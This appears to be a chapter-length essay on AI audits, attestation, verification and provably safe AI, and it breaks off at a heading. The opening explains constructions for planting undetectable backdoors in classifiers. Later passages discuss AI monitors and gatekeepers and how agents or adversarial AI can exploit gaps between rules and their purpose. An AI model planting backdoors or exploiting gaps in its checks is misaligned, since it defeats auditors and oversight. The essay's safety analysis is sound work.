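An evaluator who could read every number in a model might still miss a *backdoor* hidden by its maker. A backdoor lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results about hidden backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

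Suppose the firm buys a filter that reads scanned invoices and flags suspicious ones. In the first construction, the dishonest maker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the faintest details of the scan. If the signature is valid, the filter labels the invoice genuine, so the maker can get any forged invoice accepted by signing it. A tester who lacks the signing key and can only submit invoices would have to forge a signature to find an invoice whose label the check changes. This works for any classifier if unforgeable digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

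An auditor who could read the filter's program would notice the signature check. The second construction works even against such an auditor, but only for certain simple networks. These networks have a layer of random numbers that training doesn't change, and the maker replaces them with numbers that look equally random but follow a secret pattern. No efficient procedure can tell the tampered network from an untampered one, even given the whole network and its training data. The proof assumes that *continuous learning with errors*, a problem related to those behind some post-quantum cryptography, is hard to solve.

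The second result shows that full access to a model doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor. It doesn't cover the large language models that run today's agents, so it doesn't show that inspecting them is useless. An auditor may also be able to prevent a backdoor that inspection can't detect. For example, the second construction fails if the auditor supplies the random numbers and can confirm that the maker used them.

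### Was it the same model?

A favourable audit is of little use to customers if the company audits one model and then serves them another. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth, Bill Marino and Alastair Beresford proposed using the protected hardware described earlier to connect the two:

1. The company loads its model into a protected environment, and the auditor loads the test questions and the program that scores the answers. The company doesn't see the questions, and the auditor doesn't see the model's weights.
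2. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program.
3. The company later serves customers from a protected environment, which attests to the hash of the model it is running.
4. A customer compares the model's hash in the two statements.

The researchers built a prototype and ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. The design reveals whether the company has switched models. It also keeps the test questions secret, so the company can't train its model on them.

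A matching hash shows that the model in use is the one that got the stated score, if the hardware is sound. It doesn't show that the questions were good or rule out a backdoor, since a model with a backdoor would still match its own hash. Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so an audit expires automatically, as Brundage and colleagues want. But a company that updates its model every week would need 52 audits a year. Automated tests could keep up with that more easily than interviews with staff.

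### When audits become paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can spread without anyone knowing whether they work. He was writing mainly about Britain, where audits had expanded from company accounts into places such as hospitals and universities. Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's internal controls, because its work was too large or too specialised for them to judge. Organisations then reshaped their work to produce records that auditors could check. When an audit failed, people usually asked for more auditing.

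The White House Accord fits this description rather well. The first layer monitors the models, the second checks the monitoring, the third checks it from outside, and in the fourth, people read the reports. A company could satisfy the last three without anyone in those layers examining a model. However, the Accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, and organisations like METR test models directly.

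The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly safety paperwork can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. It had a *safety case*, a documented argument that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise.

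The Nimrod had an independent adviser on paper, so its history is also a warning about the Accord's third layer. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter and more practical ones. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would not start by assuming the system was safe.

There is also good evidence that audits can change what people do. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken reported an experiment with road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Projects usually had a 4 per cent chance of being audited by the government. Telling villages in advance that their project would certainly be audited reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Olken measured this by having engineers dig up samples of the roads and estimate their actual cost.

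Who chooses and pays the auditor greatly affects how accurate an audit is. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), found that these auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent were. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants cut their pollution. Under the Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor.

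Audits can also find faults that no written rule covers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was of little use for judging the overall risk. The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From one of the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. A program that checked whether 1.97 is less than 2 would have passed the public sentence, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

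## From a valid record to a safe outcome

A program can confirm that 1.97 is less than 2, but METR's concern was what the sentence would lead readers to believe. Payments have a similar gap. A program can confirm that the firm's record satisfies the specification, but the manager wants to know whether the money is safe. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. **Sound checking.** The checker accepts only true statements.
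2. **Complete checking.** Every relevant action went through the check, and the check allowed for everything the action could do.
3. **Fidelity.** The recorded state is a true description of the world.
4. **Adequacy.** Any world that such a state truly describes is safe, provided the state satisfies the specification.

Therefore the outcome is safe.

### Why the argument is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If the state satisfied the specification at the start, sound and complete checking ensures that it still does. Fidelity means that this state describes the real world, and adequacy means that any world it describes is safe.

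Ciliberto and colleagues prove a precise version, Theorem 3. Their earlier theorem used assumptions A1 to A4 to show that the state always satisfies the contract's constraint. The new one adds two assumptions about the world:

- **A5, fidelity:** the state describes the world when the contract starts. If state *s* describes world *w*, and an operation covered by its model can turn them into *s′* and *w′*, then *s′* describes *w′*. This has to hold at every moment during the operation, not only at its end.
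- **A6, adequacy:** for every world *w* and state *s*, if *s* describes *w* and *s* satisfies the constraint, then *w* is safe.

Under A1 to A6, the world is safe at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The proof uses A5 to show that the state still describes the world truly after each operation, and therefore throughout the contract. By the earlier theorem, the state also satisfies the constraint throughout. A6 then implies that the world is safe at every moment.

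A description doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the system has reserved 1,828 euros for the invoice, and the bank takes 1,812. Let "the state describes the world" mean that the bank has taken no more than the system reserved. Then:

1,812 ≤ 1,828 ≤ 2,000

The first inequality follows from fidelity and the second from the constraint. Adequacy is the step from these two inequalities to the conclusion that the firm has spent at most 2,000 euros, and in this case that step is simple arithmetic.

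Someone has to choose what each entry in the state means. In the travel contract, an entry for a hotel might mean that the hotel issued a confirmation, or that it is still holding the room. If the hotel later cancels, only the first claim is still true. That claim is easier to keep true, but it is less useful to a family that needs a room.

Because the argument is valid, anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one premise. If a premise is false, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed, but the firm may still be lucky and lose nothing.

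### Lifts and radar

The argument is older than AI agents. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a version of it in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave later wrote that for requirements, the environment is not the most important thing but the only thing. The paper distinguishes three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises for students:

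- A *requirement* expresses what the customer wants from the project.
- *Domain knowledge* describes how the world is, with or without the machine.
- A *specification* describes what the machine must do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship between a specification and a requirement as *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*, meaning that one can deduce the requirement (*R*) from the specification (*S*) and facts about the environment (*E*). His example is a lift that should stop level with a floor. As the car rises, a sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the software switches off the motor. The car travels another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If wear later lets the car travel 10 inches after the motor stops, it will stop 1.75 inches too high, although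 the software still meets its specification.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Smith argued that every program works with a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification that uses the same model, so it can't show that the model fits the world. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

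### Bugs around verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A *distributed system* runs on several computers. These three kept copies of the same data on different computers and followed a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Programmers often get such protocols wrong.

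After more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers had found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces | Complete checking |
| The verification tools | 3 | After an interruption, a tool could approve an incorrect program | Sound checking |
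| The specifications | 2 | One did not require the system to carry out a duplicated request only once | Adequacy |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. One system used an algorithm proven correct for a reliable network, but sent its updates by a method that can deliver the same packet twice, so a late duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In a purchasing system, this might restore an account number that a supplier had stopped using. In another of the buggy systems, if a user put a line break inside a request, the server would read it as two requests, and later requests then got each other's answers.

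A firm's payment system could receive a duplicated request for 1,800 euros, pay it twice and still comply with a specification like the one in the table.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers looked specifically for bugs there. They found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs apparently worked where they applied. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny share of the trusted base, and the researchers built a testing tool that detects 13 of the bugs. They studied only three research prototypes and may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base, such as in the operating system. Still, a firm with a verified payment gateway would do well to focus its testing on the code between the gateway and the bank.

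### A step missing from the model

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this *handshake* keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could often read the traffic anyway. The attack goes like this:

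1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its encrypted packets.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.
4. New packets now have the same key and the same numbers as earlier ones, so the phone disguises them in the same way.

A simplified example shows why the last step is dangerous. Suppose the phone disguises an amount by adding the secret digits 5729 to it, one digit at a time and without carrying. Then 1800 becomes 6529. If it uses the same digits for 2100, the result is 7829. An attacker who guesses that the second amount was 2100 can subtract it from 7829 to get 5729, then use those digits to recover the first amount.

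The 2005 proof was still correct, since the attack never reveals the key. But its model had no step for installing the key, so nobody had checked that the key is installed only once. Software updates fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key that is already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a new proof that includes key installation in its model.

One could also call this a failure of adequacy, because a secret key was not enough to keep messages secret. Either way, the remedy was to add the missing step to the model. A model of payments could have the same flaw if it omitted what the payment software does when the bank's confirmation is late. If the software resends the instruction, the firm may pay 1,800 euros twice after a single check.

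### On the ground or not

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. To slow down, it needed its *spoilers*, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and its *thrust reversers*, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using the reversers in the air would be catastrophic, so a computer allowed them only when it judged the aircraft to be on the ground. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), it used these tests:

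- For the spoilers, both main landing gears had to carry at least 6,300 kilograms each, or the wheels on both had to be turning faster than 72 knots.
- For the reversers, both gears had to carry that load.

The aircraft's right gear touched down lightly 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h), hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

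O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a textbook extract, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the braking software, which had worked as specified. The failure was one of fidelity, because for nine seconds the computer treated the aircraft as airborne while it was running along the runway on one gear. The sensors measured load and wheel speed, which are usually, but not always, reliable signs of a landing. The crew's fast landing, a strong tailwind and water on the runway also contributed. A looser test for landing would have helped in Warsaw, but it might have let the thrust reversers open in flight.

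Jackson describes a simpler case from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. An indicator in the control room showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because it measured only whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "valve shut" meant. He calls such a definition a *designation*. It links a term in the specification to a rule for recognising what the term refers to. A firm's records need designations too, because "paid" might mean that the firm sent the instruction, that the bank accepted it, or that the supplier has the money.

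### A valid vote

Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose members voted on how to run it. Members who had deposited more had more votes. If a proposal was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes, a program could put it into effect immediately.

In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to send themselves the project's funds. A day later, they took out *flash loans* of about a billion dollars. A flash loan requires no security because the whole transaction is cancelled unless the borrower repays the loan within it. In a single transaction, the attacker borrowed and deposited the money, gained more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loans. The project lost about 182 million dollars, of which the attacker kept roughly 80 million.

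The program had counted the votes correctly and recorded the deposits accurately, but the voting rule was inadequate. A two-thirds vote was supposed to indicate broad support from people with a lasting interest in the project, yet the attacker needed the money for only a few seconds. A rule that counted only deposits made before the proposal would have stopped this attack.

Honest members might never have used this gap, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent trying to do as well as it can within the rules will exploit differences between the rules and their purpose. A court can also consider what a clause in an ordinary contract was for, whereas Beanstalk's program paid out immediately.

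### The forged invoice, premise by premise

The forged invoice was within the limit and named an approved payee, so the agent's certificate was valid. The money still went to the fraudster because a clerk had accepted the false bank details.

| Premise | What it requires here | Does the certificate show this? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | No | Yes |
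| Complete checking | The payment went through the check, the bank kept to its terms, and the agent had no other route to the bank | Only that this payment passed the check | Yes |
| Fidelity | The account on the list belongs to the supplier | No | No |
| Adequacy | Keeping to the limit and the list prevents losses from fraud and error | No | No |

The certificate covers only part of one premise, but it is the part that changes with every payment. The firm can establish most of the rest once and rely on it until something changes, such as the bank's terms or the software.

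The firm might try to restore fidelity by redefining the entry from "the supplier's account" to "the account in the latest update that a clerk accepted". The state is then true, since a clerk did accept the new account. But adequacy fails for another reason, because paying whatever account a clerk accepted doesn't prevent fraud. The new definition moves the error from one premise to another, so the firm still needs new evidence, for example from calling the supplier on its old telephone number before changing the account.

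That call would probably have exposed this fraud, but to stop a real supplier from overbilling, the specification would also have to require a matching order and a delivery.

### Assurance cases

Since a certificate leaves most of the premises open, the firm needs to keep track of them. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has a certain property, with evidence for each condition that the argument depends on. The Nimrod's safety case was one. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest marking how the parties deal with each condition:

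- **Proved:** a mathematical argument establishes it from stated premises.
- **Assigned:** a named party undertakes to keep it true and answers for failures.
- **Mitigated:** tests, monitoring or second checks make a failure less likely or less harmful.
- **Accepted:** the parties know that it may fail and go ahead anyway.

A condition can have more than one mark. For the firm's payments, part of the case might look like this:

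| Condition | Evidence | How the firm deals with it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | Two separately written checkers must both accept | Mitigated | Supplier of the control system |
| The agent has no other route to the bank | Review of who holds the bank credentials | Assigned | IT department |
| The bank charges at most 1 per cent plus 10 euros | The bank's terms and past statements | Assigned | Bank |
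| The system reserves money before it instructs the bank | Proof about the payment software | Proved | Developer |
| The listed account is the supplier's | Telephone call before any change | Mitigated | Accounts department |
| The goods arrived | Signed receipt that names the order | Assigned | Warehouse |
| The rules cover every important kind of fraud | Review of past frauds | Accepted | Finance director |

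Requiring two checkers to accept the same statement is a strong safeguard because only one of them needs to be sound. The bank's promise to refund any excess charges is weaker than it may look. The firm knows who will pay for a failure, but it still needs evidence that the bank keeps to its terms.

Fidelity usually breaks down into several smaller conditions for different people to answer for. Ciliberto and colleagues describe three common types:

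- **Custody.** Nobody else can change the record or issue the instructions that it lists. The firm can support this by keeping the bank credentials inside the control system.
- **Formal interfaces.** An outside service sends only the kinds of reply that its specification allows, and the firm's software records them faithfully. A signature can show that a reply came from the bank, but not that the bank will honour it.
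- **Domain invariants.** Something outside the record stays true. Suppose the firm takes an empty mailbox to mean that no supplier has an unanswered complaint. This is right only if the mail service never loses a message before somebody has dealt with it.

These conditions also help when something changes. If the bank raises its charges, the firm can see which arguments relied on the old charges and review only those.

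An assurance case can contain only the conditions that somebody thought of. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so the brake could release while the driver is still waiting. A handbrake designer might reasonably consider air conditioning outside their job. Van Lamsweerde also singles out assumptions about what people will do, which may need a written procedure to make them true. The telephone call to the supplier is one such assumption.

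Even a complete list may not justify much confidence. If the firm is 95 per cent sure of each of the seven conditions in the table, and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is only about 70 per cent. The chance of a safe outcome is higher, because most payments would turn out well even if a condition failed, but the argument supports no more than 70 per cent confidence.

### Looking for gaps in the specification

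The table's last row, on whether the rules are enough, is the weakest. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems they call *formalizer agents* to help write specifications. A formalizer would draft the rules from what people say they want, explain the draft in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the rules but nobody intended. If a travel contract required a flight and a hotel but didn't require their dates to match, the formalizer could show the family a trip with a flight in May and a hotel in June.

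For the firm's rule about the limit and the approved list, a search might turn up:

- two payments of 1,800 euros for the same invoice
- an invoice for 3,600 euros that the agent paid in two halves
- a payment to an account that somebody added to the list an hour earlier

The manager would probably reject all three, and each rejection suggests a new rule. Finding rules this way is much easier than trying to think of every problem in advance. The firm can then run the search again with the stricter rules.

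But the search can use only the facts in the model. If the state lists only an amount, a supplier number and an invoice number, a forged invoice may look identical to a genuine one. The search can't show the manager the difference until somebody adds another field, such as one for the signed delivery receipt. The method also depends on the manager recognising a bad outcome, which becomes less likely after dozens of examples.

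Formalizers could also help in negotiations by explaining how a change to one clause affects what the other side may do. The family should then be wary of relying on a formalizer that the travel agency supplies. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested how well any of this works. They say a proper test would need examples designed to satisfy the contract while defeating its purpose.

### "Is this what we wanted?"

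Once someone has defined what the state means, what the constraint is and what counts as safe, adequacy (A6) is a mathematical statement, and a checker can verify a proof of it. In the budget example, "safe" meant that the firm spends at most 2,000 euros, and the proof took one line.

But the manager wanted to avoid losing money to fraud and error, and "spends at most 2,000 euros" is only an attempt to write that down. The firm could write a better definition and prove that the specification satisfies it, but the manager would then have to ask whether that definition is right, and the same would go for any later one. A proof connects one formal statement to another, and the manager's goal is not a formal statement. It may not even be settled. The manager had always kept monthly spending under 5,000 euros but never thought of this as a rule until the agent broke it, and the finance director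 might have preferred a different figure.

The firm can still collect evidence by running last year's payments, including known frauds, through the proposed specification. If four out of five known frauds would have passed, the specification is clearly inadequate. If none would have passed, the result is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of fraud that somebody has already tried and the firm has discovered.

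## Proofs that a whole AI system is safe

Some researchers want to prove that an entire AI system is safe in the world, even if it is more intelligent than the people who run it. Those people would then not need to understand its reasoning or trust its intentions. This goal is much broader than protecting one bank account from one agent's mistakes, which is what a firm tries to do when it tests its payment rules against past frauds.

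In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for proving that whole AI systems are safe, which they call the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). They argue that an AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and that a cheap and simple device can check its proofs. They therefore propose surrounding AI systems with machines that act only when they receive a proof. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it. A *provable meta-contract* controls changes to such rules, for example by requiring a vote.

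Suppose terrorists want to use an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make its DNA, and drones to spread it. Under the proposal, the design software would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for people. The chips in data centres would run only certified programs. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without safety proofs of their own, and any one of these four checks would be enough to stop the attack.

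Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about language models, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They propose using neural networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs, which would be proof-carrying code on a vast scale. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

One of their examples suggests how difficult that part is. They think it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also repeat the story, which the US Air Force has disputed, that the launch code for American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock with that code could satisfy the specification, because anyone who typed eight zeros would have valid credentials.

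### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. An AI system is *guaranteed safe* in their sense if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
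- A **safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the purchasing agent, the specification might be that the firm loses at most 10,000 euros a year to fraud. The world model would have to cover the bank, the suppliers, the clerk who updates account details and the fraudsters who write to the clerk. Without such a model, the verifier could establish which payments the agent requests, but not what happens to the money.

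The guarantee doesn't have to be a proof that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, which covers roughly these kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it might establish about the firm's yearly losses |
|---|---|
| Tests | None of 500 simulated frauds succeeded |
| An estimate that improves with computing time | The risk of losing over 10,000 euros seems to be 2 per cent, but the error is unknown |
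| An estimate with a known error | The risk is 2 per cent, give or take 1 percentage point |
| A sound bound | The risk is at most 1 per cent |
| A formal proof | Such a loss can't happen |

Only the last three count as strong guarantees, and all three are relative to the world model.

World models also vary in quality. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top, the system needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. "The gateway never approves a request for more than 2,000 euros" comes close, since it doesn't matter who the suppliers are. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of what people might want, which nobody knows how to write.

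Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for errors in the model. If the verifier proves that the system will meet its specification for *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system should meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the firm pays 10,000 invoices a year and the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong about each, the proof supports about 90 per cent confidence for the year. For 99 per cent, the chance would have to be about 1 in a million. The firm could hardly measure that rate from its own records, because it would need a century to pay a million invoices. Fraudsters also look for the cases that the model gets wrong.

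Testing also relies on assumptions about the future. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a car that has driven a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. Although OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A world model at least makes the assumptions explicit, so people can argue about them.

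### Proofs about symbols

The most basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Drones and bridges don't come with proofs that they will never fail. Engineers sometimes prove that a spacecraft's software is free of certain faults, but they can only estimate how likely the spacecraft is to land safely.

In reply to a critic, the researcher Martinez Suñe points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Other defenders add that an inexact model can still be useful if it errs on the safe side. The cap on bank charges worked this way. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that every approach to AI safety relies on some beliefs about the world.

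These replies are sound, but they still leave the guarantee dependent on the model's fidelity to the real world, just as the firm's certificate was. A proof can establish only what is impossible in the model, so Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible" is true only if the same thing is impossible in the real world.

One safeguard is a monitor that checks whether events stay within what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they don't. If the guarantee depends on the model, it makes sense to keep checking the model, although some critics argue that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. The monitor is less useful when the first sign of an error is the disaster itself.

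### Bodies and minds

Critics also doubt that anyone can model the most worrying dangers in enough detail. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified bacterial cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Defenders reply that a safety proof can address a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require a model of the body. Another suggestion is to check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, which would require modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Narrower questions are much more practical, but they miss some dangers. A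 list of known pathogens doesn't include new ones, and DNA can do harm without entering a human cell, for instance by making bacteria produce a toxin.

Human behaviour is even harder to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model should list the actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities, and that the proof should hold for all of them. In the purchasing example, the clerk might accept a fraudster's account number. This possibility exposes a real weakness in the firm's procedure, and the money can't be proved safe until the firm changes that procedure so that no clerk can update an account alone.

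This works well because the clerk has few relevant choices. A chatbot's user might do almost anything with an answer, so if the model allowed for every use, the chatbot could say very little that was provably safe. Some defenders accept this and recommend the approach for power grids and supply chains rather than chatbots. It may be valuable there, but limiting it to those uses leaves little protection against an AI that manipulates people in conversation.

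Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But it doesn't follow that anyone can build the model that a safety proof needs, because the proof has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker has to understand only one.

### Unknown starting points

Even perfect laws of physics don't predict much without data about the current state of the world. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on the state of human cells, and detailed data about cells is hard to get. In 2024, scientists at Google and Harvard published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

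Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they say they would infer the missing facts from observations and allow cautiously for the remaining uncertainty. A proof often needs only a range of possible values, but too wide a range rules out harmless actions, as it did with the purchasing agent's budget. A cautious model of the body may likewise leave a drug company unable to prove that any drug is safe. The approach is therefore practical only if the model still permits enough useful activity after allowing for the unknowns.

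### Designing for verification

No procedure can verify every possible program, but engineers can design systems from the start so that proofs about them are feasible. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components of this kind withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, in a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

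This is the best reply to the critics when the aim is to protect a system from attack, but it is less convincing when the aim is to stop the system from harming anything else. A program might send an ordinary request that triggers an unknown bug in another company's database. To rule this out, the world model would have to include that database and its bugs, which the program's designers don't control.

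Design rules also work better with honest designers. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Defenders of formal methods would like AI systems to prove that their bridge designs follow the engineers' rules. But engineers wrote those rules for designers who want the bridge to stay up. An AI trying to make it fall could look for a weakness the rules don't cover.

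### Is this the machine in the proof?

Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but a proof about a DNA synthesiser also has to describe the actual machine. Its wiring might differ from the design, or somebody might have added a secret way to control it. Finding out might mean taking it apart. Customers who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on.

The usual reply is to combine the proof with attestation and with hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That helps as long as nobody extracts the attestation keys. Ammann's list of problems that still need work includes how to give people who didn't produce a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using.

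### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, with a *gatekeeper* that checked its outputs. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

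Nine teams began to prepare applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One set out to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes, and the other to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that a third team, which works on medicine supplies, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

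The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled the next funding round for physical applications but let existing projects finish. It said that events had falsified its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

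The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-written proofs, with cybersecurity as their first use. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the growing danger of cyberattacks. Software is also much easier to model than a power grid or a human body, but ARIA does not present the change as a concession to the critics, and it still hopes to return to physical systems.

*Safeguarded AI* is due to end in late 2027. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* gives a budget of £20 million for the security projects. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and independent testers will attack what they build. In early December 2026, ARIA was still inviting proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The page did not yet name the winners of the previous call or describe a finished demonstration. The programme has produced models, tools and plans, but it has not yet shown that a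 whole AI system in the physical world can have a useful safety guarantee.

### What cheap proof changes

Critics also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications. The prediction about proofs quickly came true. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. The best result they could report was an AI system that had proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems from one library, all of which humans had already proved. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs that settled famous open problems in mathematics.

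Proofs about software have become easier to produce too. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified important security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in four weeks. People reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the project. It covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app.

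Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will come to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will then need to examine carefully. This seems right, because making a proof easier to produce doesn't make its premises any more likely to be true. Ciliberto and colleagues say that AI is removing the labor of writing specifications and proofs by hand, but they still consider capturing the parties' intentions a substantial task. They suggest reusing reviewed templates for common jobs such as payments.

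The benefit of making proofs easier to produce therefore depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include translating a program into another programming language. The old program largely defines what the new one should do, so most of the remaining work is proof. Another of their examples is medical diagnosis, where the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. That only restates the goal, and no verifier could use it until somebody had defined a correct diagnosis.

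Models need evidence from the world as well as proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn models that a program can analyse formally, and keep correcting those models with experience. The proposal rests partly on earlier research in which a learned model's error could be measured. This approach could let the firm measure ε instead of guessing it, though a new kind of fraud might make the measurement out of date.

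### Passing the check without the proof

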